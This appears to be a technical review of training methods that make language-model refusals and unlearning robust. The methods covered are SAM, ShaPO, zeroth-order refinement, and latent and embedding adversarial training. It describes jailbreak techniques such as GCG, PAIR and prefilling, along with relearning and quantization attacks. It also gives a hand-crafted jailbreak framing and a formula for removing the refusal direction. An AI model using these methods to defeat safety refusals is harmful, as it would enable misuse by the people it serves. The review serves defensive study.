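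AWP mainly stopped robustness from decaying late in training. On CIFAR-10, the final model's accuracy under attack rose from 44.4% to 54.7%, while its peak during training rose by less than 3 points. On a larger network, accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks, rose from 52.6% to 54.0%.

In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) likewise concluded that the gain comes mainly from less overfitting. Large weight perturbations made their classifiers easier to fool with altered images, perhaps because resisting both kinds of change takes more capacity than the network has. To choose v, they needed only the adversarial images that the network already classified with low loss. On a larger network, this refinement beat AWP by 4.3 points against a standard gradient attack but by only 0.8 points against another well-known attack,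 so part of the improvement may be specific to one kind of attack.

### Does resistance to weight changes carry over to inputs?

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that training against weight changes also partly protects a model against altered inputs. Such protection could let developers skip the slower search for adversarial inputs. In a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, perturbing the input gives W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, and perturbing the weights gives (W + Δ)x = Wx + Δx. Both add a small disturbance to the layer's output, so later layers that tolerate one may also tolerate the other.

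Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) made a version of this argument precise in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They showed that, for a single example, one can rewrite an input perturbation as a change of limited size to the last layer's weights. But this change depends on the example, and SAM uses one weight perturbation for a whole batch, so it does not train against each change separately.

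Zhang and colleagues also analysed a simple classifier with one reliable feature and many weak features, where small perturbations can flip only the weak ones. In this model, adversarial training and SAM both increase the relative weight on the reliable feature, but SAM's increase is much smaller. Adversarial training with radius ε multiplies that weight by η/(η − ε), where η measures how informative each weak feature is, while SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε². With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the weight and SAM raises it by 0.17%.

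The gap was smaller in real networks. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, with AutoAttack's perturbations limited to a quarter of the maximum size used in adversarial training.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial images, smallest radius | 74.3% | 57.9% |
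| Adversarial images, largest radius | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM as a substitute when ordinary accuracy matters more than robustness. Their own results weaken that advice, because adversarial training with the smallest radius lowered ordinary accuracy by only about 2 points compared with SGD and was almost twice as robust as the better SAM model. In a small language model that classified film reviews, SAM lowered the success rate of one word-level attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%.

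Later work disputes the explanation that SAM teaches a network more robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes between attacks that manipulate features the network learned from the data and attacks that exploit other quirks, which it calls "bugs". SAM clearly reduced the bugs, but manipulating the learned features did not require a larger perturbation. This fits the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which SAM gave real but limited protection.

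### Where one step misses the worst case

In the worked example, SAM's perturbation raises the loss by 0.68, about four fifths of the true maximum. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that the approximation is often inaccurate in real image classifiers and its accuracy varies during training. They also pointed out that, contrary to a common explanation of why SAM works, following its second gradient doesn't necessarily lower the worst loss nearby, because SAM computes that gradient at one point and applies it at another.

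They attribute this to the second gradient pointing closer to the worst nearby weights than the first one does. In the example, a step of length 0.1 along the second gradient, (9, 4.08), would raise the loss by 0.85, close to the maximum of 0.86. Moving against this gradient therefore takes the weights almost directly away from the worst point.

More search steps don't reliably help. The path can curve, so a gradient from far along it may be unhelpful when SAM applies it back at the start. Chen and Zhou's alternative, XSAM, measures the loss in several directions between the perturbation and the new gradient, and moves away from the worst one. It repeats this measurement only occasionally, and training time for one network on CIFAR-100 rose from 2.40 to 2.43 hours. Chen and Zhou report better accuracy than SAM across their experiments.

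Even a perfect search might find the wrong kind of damage. *Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation* (2024) points out that SAM maximises a smooth stand-in for the error rate, which a perturbation can raise by making existing mistakes worse without causing new ones. In refusal training, such a perturbation could make a model comply more confidently with requests it already fulfils, and leave its successful refusals untested.

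A fixed radius ρ also makes the attack's strength vary during training, because the loss rises by roughly ρ‖g‖ and the gradient's length ‖g‖ changes. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) proposes choosing the rise σ and setting the radius to σ/‖g‖. For a rise of 0.5, the radius would be 0.1 where the gradient has length 5 and 0.01 where it has length 50.

### Why a flat loss can mislead

Sharpness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. For example, a network might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) produce the same outputs, and the loss is zero for both. But the largest curvature at these points is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. By this measure, the second network is about 50 times sharper than the first.

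Adaptive versions of SAM allow larger changes to larger weights. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) explains that this makes the measure approximately independent of scale. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024) shows that changing weights this way is close to multiplying each one by a factor near 1 instead of adding to it. In the small network above, changing both weights by 1% has the same effect in either version.

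A model can also flatten its loss by becoming overconfident. For a choice between two answers, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one answer. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, whether or not the favoured answer is right. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, found that SAM flattens the loss mainly in this way when it trains language models from scratch. In image models, changes to the raw scores and changes to the underlying function contributed about equally to the flattening.

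This may be why models trained with SAM typically predicted text less well than those trained with AdamW, a standard method, even though SAM uses more computation per step. Singh and colleagues' remedy, Functional-SAM, perturbs the weights only when computing how the outputs depend on them, and takes the error signal from the unperturbed model. It improved on AdamW for the same number of steps, including in models with more than a billion parameters. They note that SAM has had more success in fine-tuning, where the weights move less. Fine-tuning is also when developers train refusals.

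Walter and colleagues found a similar problem with altered images. As an attack changed an image step by step, sharpness peaked where the classifier switched to a wrong answer, then fell almost to zero as the classifier became confident in that answer. They also multiplied the last layer's weights by 50, which increases confidence without changing the predicted answer. The loss then stayed almost constant for small changes to an image but rose sharply beyond a certain distance. They conclude that flatness protects a model only near the points where it was measured. Part of their analysis does not apply to transformers.

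Finally, SAM flattens only the loss it uses. Suppose the two-weight model has a third weight, c, which affects honesty but not the training loss. The gradient and curvature along c are zero, so SAM never perturbs c, even though changing it could ruin the model's honesty. If the training data contain something harmful, SAM may reinforce it. *Angel or Demon* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions about reinforcement learning, that SAM makes a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted during training) influence the weights more strongly than ordinary training does. Developers who want robust refusals or lasting unlearning therefore have to put a loss that measures those behaviours inside the inner maximum, as Yang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues do.

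## Does training at the most damaging nearby weights protect refusals and unlearning?

So far, training at perturbed weights has made refusals a little more reliable on unfamiliar requests and has slowed, but not prevented, the return of unlearned knowledge. Some published gains for refusals are much larger, but most of that improvement comes from other changes the researchers made to training at the same time.

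### Perturbing only the neurons tied to safety

ShaPO, the method that Yang and colleagues developed, adds SAM's perturbation to preference training but applies it to only a small part of the network. To find that part, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations of the last layer and predicts whether a reply is safe. The probe learns a direction p that separates safe from unsafe replies. Each neuron, when active, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. ShaPO gives neuron j, with vector v_j, the score

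$$s_j = |\langle v_j, p \rangle|$$

A neuron therefore scores highly if it pushes the activations strongly toward either the safe or the unsafe side. ShaPO selects the top 1% of neurons.

Yang and colleagues justify this choice with an experiment. Perturbing the highest-scoring neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, produced over 80% of the worst-case rise in the alignment loss. Perturbing the same number of randomly chosen neurons produced far less. This agrees with the other evidence that refusal depends on a small part of the network.

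ShaPO applies SAM at every fifth training step, perturbing only the selected neurons but updating the whole model. The other steps are ordinary preference training.

The method has two versions. The token-level version uses DPO or a similar loss. The reward-level version replaces the label on each pair of answers with a softer target from a reward model R, which scores how safe an answer is:

$$t = \sigma\big(\beta_r\,[R(y_w) - R(y_l)]\big)$$

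If the two scores are equal, t is 0.5 and the model learns to prefer neither answer. With β_r = 10, the value Yang and colleagues used, a difference of 0.3 gives a target of about 0.95.

They trained four base models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of answer pairs with safety labels. They tested the models on held-out examples from that dataset and on four other safety benchmarks, using two classifiers to judge the replies. Across those four benchmarks, the average attack success rate against Llama-3-8B was 22.9% after DPO, 1.4% after token-level ShaPO and 0.7% after reward-level ShaPO.

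### How much of the gain comes from the perturbation

Most of this gain doesn't come from the perturbation. Dr.DPO, an earlier variant of DPO that tolerates wrong labels better, reached 2.1% without perturbing any weights. Yang and colleagues also ran ablations, adding or removing one ingredient at a time. The table gives the resulting attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, as measured by one of the two classifiers.

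| Training | Same dataset | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.57% | 28.78% |
| DPO, random neurons perturbed | 26.89% | 28.56% |
| DPO, all neurons perturbed | 25.56% | 26.83% |
| DPO, safety neurons perturbed | 27.32% | 26.31% |
| DPO with reward model | 18.42% | 17.33% |
| DPO with reward model, safety neurons perturbed | 16.32% | 15.98% |
| Dr.DPO | 4.39% | 3.72% |
| Dr.DPO with reward model | 3.38% | 2.25% |
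| Dr.DPO with reward model, safety neurons perturbed | 1.13% | 1.30% |

Adding perturbation of the safety neurons to plain DPO lowered attack success on the other benchmarks by 2.5 percentage points. There was no clear benefit on the training dataset, where one classifier flagged slightly more harmful replies than after DPO alone and the other slightly fewer. Yang and colleagues expected this, because they think sensitivity to small changes matters mainly when test requests differ from the training data. Perturbing all the neurons worked almost as well as perturbing only the safety neurons, and the half-point difference could be chance, since they report one figure per setting and no variation between training runs.

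Attack success on the other benchmarks falls by 27.5 points between the first and last rows. Switching to Dr.DPO accounts for 25.1 points, the reward model for 1.5 and the perturbation for 1.0. But few attacks still succeed before the perturbation is added, and it stops about two fifths of them. With DPO and the reward model, it stops only 8% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

The perturbation may matter more in weaker models. On the four other benchmarks, Pythia-2.8B had an average attack success rate of 23.9% after Dr.DPO and 7.7% after token-level ShaPO, which uses no reward model. But the ablations cover only Llama-3-8B, so it is unclear how much of this difference the perturbation caused. The tests also measure only safety, so a model that refused everything would do very well on them.

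Yang and colleagues report that reward-level ShaPO held up best when they flipped up to 40% of the training labels. However, its reward model had been trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the larger collection that the training data came from. The reward model could therefore supply much of the information lost by flipping the labels, so this result is weak evidence that the perturbation itself helped.

### What a flatter loss guarantees

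Yang and colleagues also estimate how far the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe. Suppose the model counts as safe while its alignment loss 𝓛 is below a threshold τ, and training has reached a minimum, where the slope is zero. A change of length δ then raises the loss by at most about ½λ_max δ², so the model stays safe up to a radius of about

$$\delta \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\tau - \mathcal{L}(\theta))}{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

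The measured curvature λ_max of Llama-3-8B was 14.95 after DPO and 6.25 after token-level ShaPO. If, for example, the loss could rise by 0.5 before the model became unsafe, the safe radius would be √(1/14.95) ≈ 0.26 after DPO and √(1/6.25) = 0.40 after ShaPO.

Part of this increase again comes from the base objective, since Dr.DPO alone had a curvature of 9.50, which gives a radius of 0.32. Overconfidence may explain some of the rest, because models trained with ShaPO developed the widest gap between their scores for preferred and rejected answers. A preference loss flattens as this gap grows, even if the model is no harder to disturb.

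A radius of 0.40 is also small. The vectors of the selected neurons in Llama-3-8B contain about 19 million weights, so a change of this length, spread evenly, alters each weight by about 0.0001. If a group of weights ranges from −0.05 to 0.05, rounding them to 4 bits typically changes each one by about 0.002, 20 times as much. Rounding errors rarely point in the worst direction, so refusals may well survive them, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

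### Quantization, noise and a final round of random perturbation

In practice, rounding weights can weaken refusals considerably. Liu and colleagues, whose noise experiments appear above, also quantized Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 4-bit weights. Its attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 10.7% to 21.0%, although perplexity rose only from 8.3 to 9.0. Their strongest weight noise raised the attack success rate less, even though it damaged text prediction far more. This supports Kaya's finding that quantization errors do not act like random noise.

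Liu and colleagues' remedy is zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient from the loss alone. It picks a random direction v, measures the loss f a short distance β to either side of the current weights, and forms the estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

The average of this estimate over many directions equals the gradient of the smoothed loss used in random smoothing, so the method is closer to random smoothing than to SAM. The estimates are noisy and progress is slow, so Liu and colleagues first train the model on safety examples for 100 ordinary steps and then refine it with only 10 zeroth-order steps. In a second version, they refine only the few layers where noise and quantization raise the safety loss most.

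They measure fragility by how much random noise of scale ρ raises the loss on average:

$$\text{Rob}_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_v\big[f(\theta + \rho v)\big] - f(\theta)$$

They prove that if ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient of the ordinary loss f is zero but the gradient of the smoothed loss is not, one sufficiently small zeroth-order step reduces, on average, the gap between the two losses. This is because a short step lowers the smoothed loss in proportion to the step's length, but changes the ordinary loss only in proportion to the length squared.

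The proof assumes that ordinary training has fully converged, which 100 steps are unlikely to achieve. The permitted step also shrinks as the number of weights d grows:

$$\eta < \frac{1}{h}\cdot\frac{G^2}{G^2 + 128\,d\,\beta^2 L^4}$$

Here h limits the curvature, L limits the slope, and G is the length of the smoothed loss's gradient. For 8 billion weights, with β = 0.001 and L = 1, the largest permitted step is at most about a millionth of 1/h. The theorem gives a reason why refinement could help but guarantees only a tiny improvement.

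The table shows attack success on HarmBench for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each stage.

| Disturbance | Original model | After 100 ordinary steps | Refined, all layers | Refined, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Strong weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
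| Activation noise, 10% of standard deviation | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 19.9% |

Ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement in every row. Refinement helps most with 4-bit weights, where it lowers the figure from 9.0% to 6.7%, a difference of 7 of the 300 test requests.

Refining all the layers hardly changed the model. Perplexity went from 9.4069 to 9.4067, and under strong weight noise all three safety scores stayed exactly the same. Even a tiny change can make some weights round up instead of down, so the 4-bit result may be partly luck. When Liu and colleagues refined layers chosen by two standard measures of a layer's importance, attack success with 4-bit weights rose to 11.3% and 13.7%. They conclude that developers should choose layers by their sensitivity to disturbance. Another possible explanation is that 4-bit results vary a lot after any small change.

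Luck is a less likely explanation for another of their comparisons, in which ten zeroth-order steps left a lower average attack success rate than ten additional steps of ordinary training under every kind of disturbance they compared. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, ordinary training again accounted for most of the reduction, lowering attack success on the undisturbed model from 29.7% to 11.0%. Refinement then lowered the rate by 2.2 percentage points under the strongest activation noise. Under the other disturbances it changed the rate by a point or less, and under one level of weight noise the rate rose slightly.

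### Keeping refusals through later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the cause in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* by fine-tuning Llama-2 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They compared the weight change that most improved performance on Alpaca with the one that made harmful replies more likely. In many layers, the two changes had a cosine similarity above 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction.

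Safety-aware probing perturbs the activations of ten middle layers so that training on a task is less likely to change the weights in harmful ways. At each step, it uses a few safe and harmful replies to compute a small weight change that would make the model more harmful. It then looks for an activation perturbation that would make this weight change hurt task performance. Finally, it computes the task gradient with the perturbation in place and updates the weights.

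Across three 7-billion-parameter models, a moderation model flagged 32.5% of replies to harmful requests before fine-tuning, 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.1% after safety-aware probing. Task performance was about the same with both kinds of fine-tuning. But ordinary fine-tuning used no safety examples, so other defences are a fairer comparison. The best of them reached 25.9%. When a quarter of the fine-tuning data for Llama-2 was harmful, the rates were 47.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 32.2% with the best other defence and 29.1% with safety-aware probing.

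### Relearning as a change to the weights

Unlearning uses a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. Training minimises the forget loss plus λ times the retain loss. Fan and colleagues mainly use a forget loss called negative preference optimization (NPO), which resembles DPO with only rejected answers:

$$\ell_f(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

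This loss falls as the model gives a forget-set text x less probability than the frozen original does.

In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few texts from the forget set. Fan and colleagues treat the resulting weight change as a perturbation δ that aims to raise the forget loss, so robust unlearning becomes a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\Big]$$

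Only the forget loss ℓ_f includes the perturbation. Each update adds the forget gradient at the perturbed weights to λ times the gradient of the retain loss ℓ_r at the original weights.

In their main experiment, they removed dangerous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, using a radius of 0.01 for SAM. They define effectiveness as the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, so guessing would give 0.75. They also tried the four other loss-smoothing methods described earlier.

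| Method | MMLU accuracy | Before relearning | 20 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| NPO with random smoothing | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
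| NPO with weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

All six models had forgotten about equally well before the attack. Relearning from 60 examples almost completely reversed plain NPO, leaving its effectiveness at 0.37, close to that of the original model. Measured from that level, SAM preserved about nine tenths of the unlearning after 20 examples, while NPO preserved just over half. After 60 examples, SAM preserved only about a fifth.

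Weight averaging and random smoothing came close to SAM when the attacker made one pass through 20 examples. After three passes, SAM was far ahead of both, which suggests that worst-case perturbation helps against more persistent attacks. SAM also beat plain NPO when the attacker fine-tuned on news articles, school mathematics or film reviews instead of biology.

The benefit was smaller when the aim was to forget particular texts. Fan and colleagues used MUSE, a benchmark that measures how well a model can reproduce passages from the Harry Potter books or BBC news. Unlearning reduced this verbatim score to zero with or without SAM, but relearning restored most of it in both cases. The score for the books rose to 67.5 with NPO alone and 58.4 with SAM added, compared with 99.6 before unlearning. For news, it rose to 56.6 and 51.5, compared with 58.3.

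### The limits of the radius and the layers

A larger radius can give more protection against relearning, but it can also damage knowledge the model is supposed to keep. On the Harry Potter task, a radius of 0.001 was too small to help consistently, and the verbatim score after relearning was 70.9, slightly worse than without SAM. A radius of 0.1 lowered that score to 53.0, but the score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell from 34.7 to 23.9. Fan and colleagues write that such a large perturbation prevents effective forgetting, but in their results the model had forgotten completely before relearning at every radius.

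Relearning can also move the weights far outside the radius used in training. The first step of Adam, a common training algorithm, changes each weight by about the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 7 billion weights, that step covers a distance of about 0.8, or 80 times the radius of 0.01, and longer attacks go further. The min-max objective gives no guarantee at such distances. Any protection there depends on the forget loss staying low well beyond the region that SAM searched.

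SAM helped less when unlearning changed only a few layers. RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on dangerous topics, trains only layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr's 32. After relearning from 20 examples, its effectiveness fell from 0.66 to 0.39 without SAM and to 0.42 with it. Perturbing layers 1 to 7 protected better than perturbing layers 5 to 7 alone, but an attacker can change all 32. RMU preserved more general ability than NPO (MMLU accuracy of 0.57 versus 0.44), so a developer who chooses RMU to keep the model useful gets little extra protection from SAM.

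SAM also protected unlearning against adversarial prompts, although training never altered the input. When Fan and colleagues attacked the models with prompts from an improved version of GCG, plain NPO lost much of its effectiveness, but NPO with SAM lost none. They attribute the difference to the first few tokens of the reply. Plain NPO barely changed the model's probabilities for these tokens, so a prompt that gets the old answer started can bring back the rest. NPO with SAM changed the probabilities for the first tokens as well as later ones. Random smoothing protected the model equally well, so this benefit does not seem to require a worst-case perturbation.

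### Quantization and a stricter relearning test

Quantization can bring back unlearned knowledge without any relearning. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same laboratory as Fan's, examined how the choice of training algorithm affects this. The researchers used NPO with different algorithms to unlearn the MUSE texts, then stored the models in 4 bits. The models had forgotten about equally well before quantization, but afterward the one trained with Sophia, an algorithm that uses information about curvature, had recovered the most. The one trained with Adam recovered somewhat less, and the one trained with a version of Adam that uses only the sign of each update recovered less still.

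Lang and colleagues argue that cruder updates produce weights that are harder to disturb, and propose mixing ordinary and zeroth-order steps. Liu and colleagues later applied a similar idea to refusals. The quantization results may have a simpler explanation. Earlier researchers found that a higher learning rate also helps unlearning survive quantization, perhaps because rounding is less likely to cancel a larger weight change.

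*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extends the SAM approach to models that process images as well as text, aiming to remove hallucinations in a way that withstands relearning. A separate group, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), retested the approach on language models in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, with less encouraging results. They divided the facts to be forgotten into two sets with as little overlap as possible, made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn both, fine-tuned it on the larger set, and tested it on the other. If the model regains facts that were not in the fine-tuning data, unlearning hid them rather than erased them.

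In this test, SAM sometimes slightly reduced the amount of knowledge that returned, but these improvements often came with a loss of general ability. The retest used a different model and attack, so it isn't an exact replication. Xiao and colleagues were also comparing SAM with their own method.

They explain the fragility of unlearning by looking at the directions in which a model's activations vary on the forget set. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Standard unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified mathematical model, the share that relearning reverses along direction k after T steps is approximately

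$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning has to work through the minor ones.

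On questions about cyberattacks, the original model scored 57.6%. An existing unlearning method called MLP Breaking reduced this to 27.3%, but relearning raised it back to 55.8%. With the new method added, the score after relearning was still 52.0%. An earlier technique called CIR, which filters dominant directions out of the gradient, lowered it to 37.2%, and the two together lowered it to 31.6%. General ability fell very little, with MMLU accuracy at 64.7% with both, compared with 65.1% for the original model. In this test, choosing which directions to change gave more reliable protection than flattening the loss with SAM.

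## How does adversarial training on activations work, and does it strengthen refusals?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's activations while training it to refuse. Most known jailbreaks succeed less often against models trained this way than against models with ordinary refusal training. In tests from 2026, LAT produced similar gains on more models, but it hardly helped against requests hidden in computer code and sometimes made models refuse many more harmless requests.

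### One step of targeted training

Sheshadri and colleagues introduced the targeted form, which starts with a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful reply r. They generated the requests with Mistral-7B, took the harmful replies from a model trained to be helpful, and took the refusals from Llama-2-7B-chat.

An inner loop first attacks the model. It adds a perturbation δ to the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and adjusts all four layers' perturbations together to minimise

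$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

Here P(r | x, δ) is the probability that the perturbed model gives to the harmful reply. The first term falls as that reply becomes likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes unlikely. The search uses projected gradient descent, which repeats a small step of size α against the gradient:

$$\delta_l \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_l - \alpha\,\nabla_{\delta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big)$$

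The projection Π_ε shortens the perturbation at layer l whenever its length (L2 norm) exceeds ε. Each layer has its own limit. The perturbation covers only the prompt's positions, because the prompt is the only text shared by the attack, which uses the harmful reply, and the later update, which uses the refusal.

Training then holds δ fixed and updates the weights to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = -\log P(c \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(r \mid x, \delta)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

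The last term preserves ordinary behaviour on UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations, which the model processes without perturbation. For Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues trained on the conversations directly. For Llama-3, they penalised the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved. They found that the KL penalty generally worked better.

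Suppose a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.8 and the harmful reply 0.1. The first two terms of the training loss add up to only 0.33, so ordinary refusal training has little left to correct. If a perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.7, the same terms add up to 3.51, and the next update is much larger. The inner loop doesn't maximise exactly the same loss that the outer step minimises, so the guarantee of a true min-max problem doesn't strictly apply.

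### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Casper and colleagues had earlier used an untargeted inner loop. They perturbed the activations of one layer, usually an early one in transformers, and kept them within the range that occurred in the same batch. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of people being injured and tested it on misleading human-written examples. LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary and robust performance only about 1% more than perturbing the embeddings did.

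An untargeted attack needs no examples of harmful replies, but it can succeed by making the model produce nonsense instead of a refusal, and training against nonsense may teach the model little about resisting compliance. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two forms on Llama-3-8B. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT or slightly worse against most jailbreaks, but much worse against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Both of these attacks steer the model toward a particular compliant answer, as a targeted perturbation does. Untargeted LAT did less harm to general performance.

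### The refusal experiment

Sheshadri and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) trained each version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times with different random seeds. The table gives average attack success rates. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite a request until the attack succeeds, AutoPrompt searches for effective strings of tokens much as GCG does, and many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

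| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone kept direct requests from ever succeeding but made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. With LAT, PAIR succeeded about a quarter as often as after refusal training alone, and prefilling succeeded half as often.

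The version with LAT also included adversarial training on the embeddings, so the Llama-3 results don't show how much LAT itself contributed. The Llama-2-7B-chat experiment separates their effects. Refusal training with embedding perturbations but without LAT lowered the success rate of PAIR from 17.7% to 3.0%, prefilling from 27.7% to 4.3% and GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness of the methods tested, but few attacks were still succeeding without it.

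The absolute attack success rates are uncertain. After reading replies by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that for some attacks, most of the successes recorded by their automated grader may be false positives. HarmBench's classifier labeled even more attacks successful. It put PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 at 54.0%, compared with 8.9% from the automated grader, though it ranked the training methods similarly. Sheshadri and colleagues could also still jailbreak their best Llama-3 model by hand, for instance by presenting a question about making an incendiary weapon as history schoolwork.

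### Perturbing the embeddings

The embedding-space method in that experiment comes from Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a separate perturbation to E(v_i), the embedding vector of each token v_i in the prompt:

$$E(v_1) + \delta_1,\; \ldots,\; E(v_n) + \delta_n, \qquad \|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon$$

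The attack takes ten gradient steps to make a harmful reply likely, and can change each embedding by at most ε, set to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's size. The resulting vectors usually don't correspond to real words, but finding them is far faster than searching for an adversarial prompt made of real words.

The weight update resembles the one in LAT, except that CAT lowers log P(r), where r is the harmful reply, and LAT lowers −log(1 − P(r)). If the probability of the harmful reply falls from 1% to 0.01%, log P(r) drops by 4.6 and LAT's term drops by only 0.01. CAT therefore keeps training the model to make harmful replies less likely even when they are already very unlikely, and Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to limit this. They also tried LAT's term but found no setting that left a model both robust and useful, although Sheshadri and colleagues later used that term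 successfully.

The experiments tested five model families with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests each. CAT made all five more robust on average, but PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral. A variant called CAPO uses a loss similar to DPO and needs no harmless conversations. With CAPO, no attack by GCG, AutoDAN (which evolves jailbreak prompts) or PAIR succeeded against Phi-3-mini. Because the test used only 40 requests, the true success rate could still be up to about 7%.

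These gains depended on the perturbation, because Gemma became no more robust when Xhonneux and colleagues trained it with CAPO but without the attack. Across several versions of Gemma, resistance to embedding attacks during training correlated at 0.99 with resistance to GCG afterwards, but their reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a comparison of only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why training against embedding attacks also protects against text attacks.

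The models also learned superficial features of the training requests, most of which were commands. They tended to refuse requests that began with "Tell me", including harmless ones such as a request for a story, but to accept the same requests when they began with "Could you please", including harmful ones about a bomb.

### Removing the refusal direction

LAT and CAT both search for a new perturbation at each step. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaced the search with a calculation. Their method, ReFAT, builds on earlier evidence that chat models represent the harmfulness of a request largely along one direction in the residual stream. They estimate this direction at each layer as the difference between the average activations h for harmful and harmless requests:

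$$r = \overline{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

With r̂ as the unit vector along r, removing the direction means replacing the activation's component along r̂ with the average component for harmless requests:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r + \overline{(\hat r \cdot h)}_{\text{harmless}}\,\hat r$$

A harmful request then looks harmless to the later layers along this direction. ReFAT makes this change to a random share of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. It leaves out the final term during training to save time. It also recalculates r every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction shifts as the weights change.

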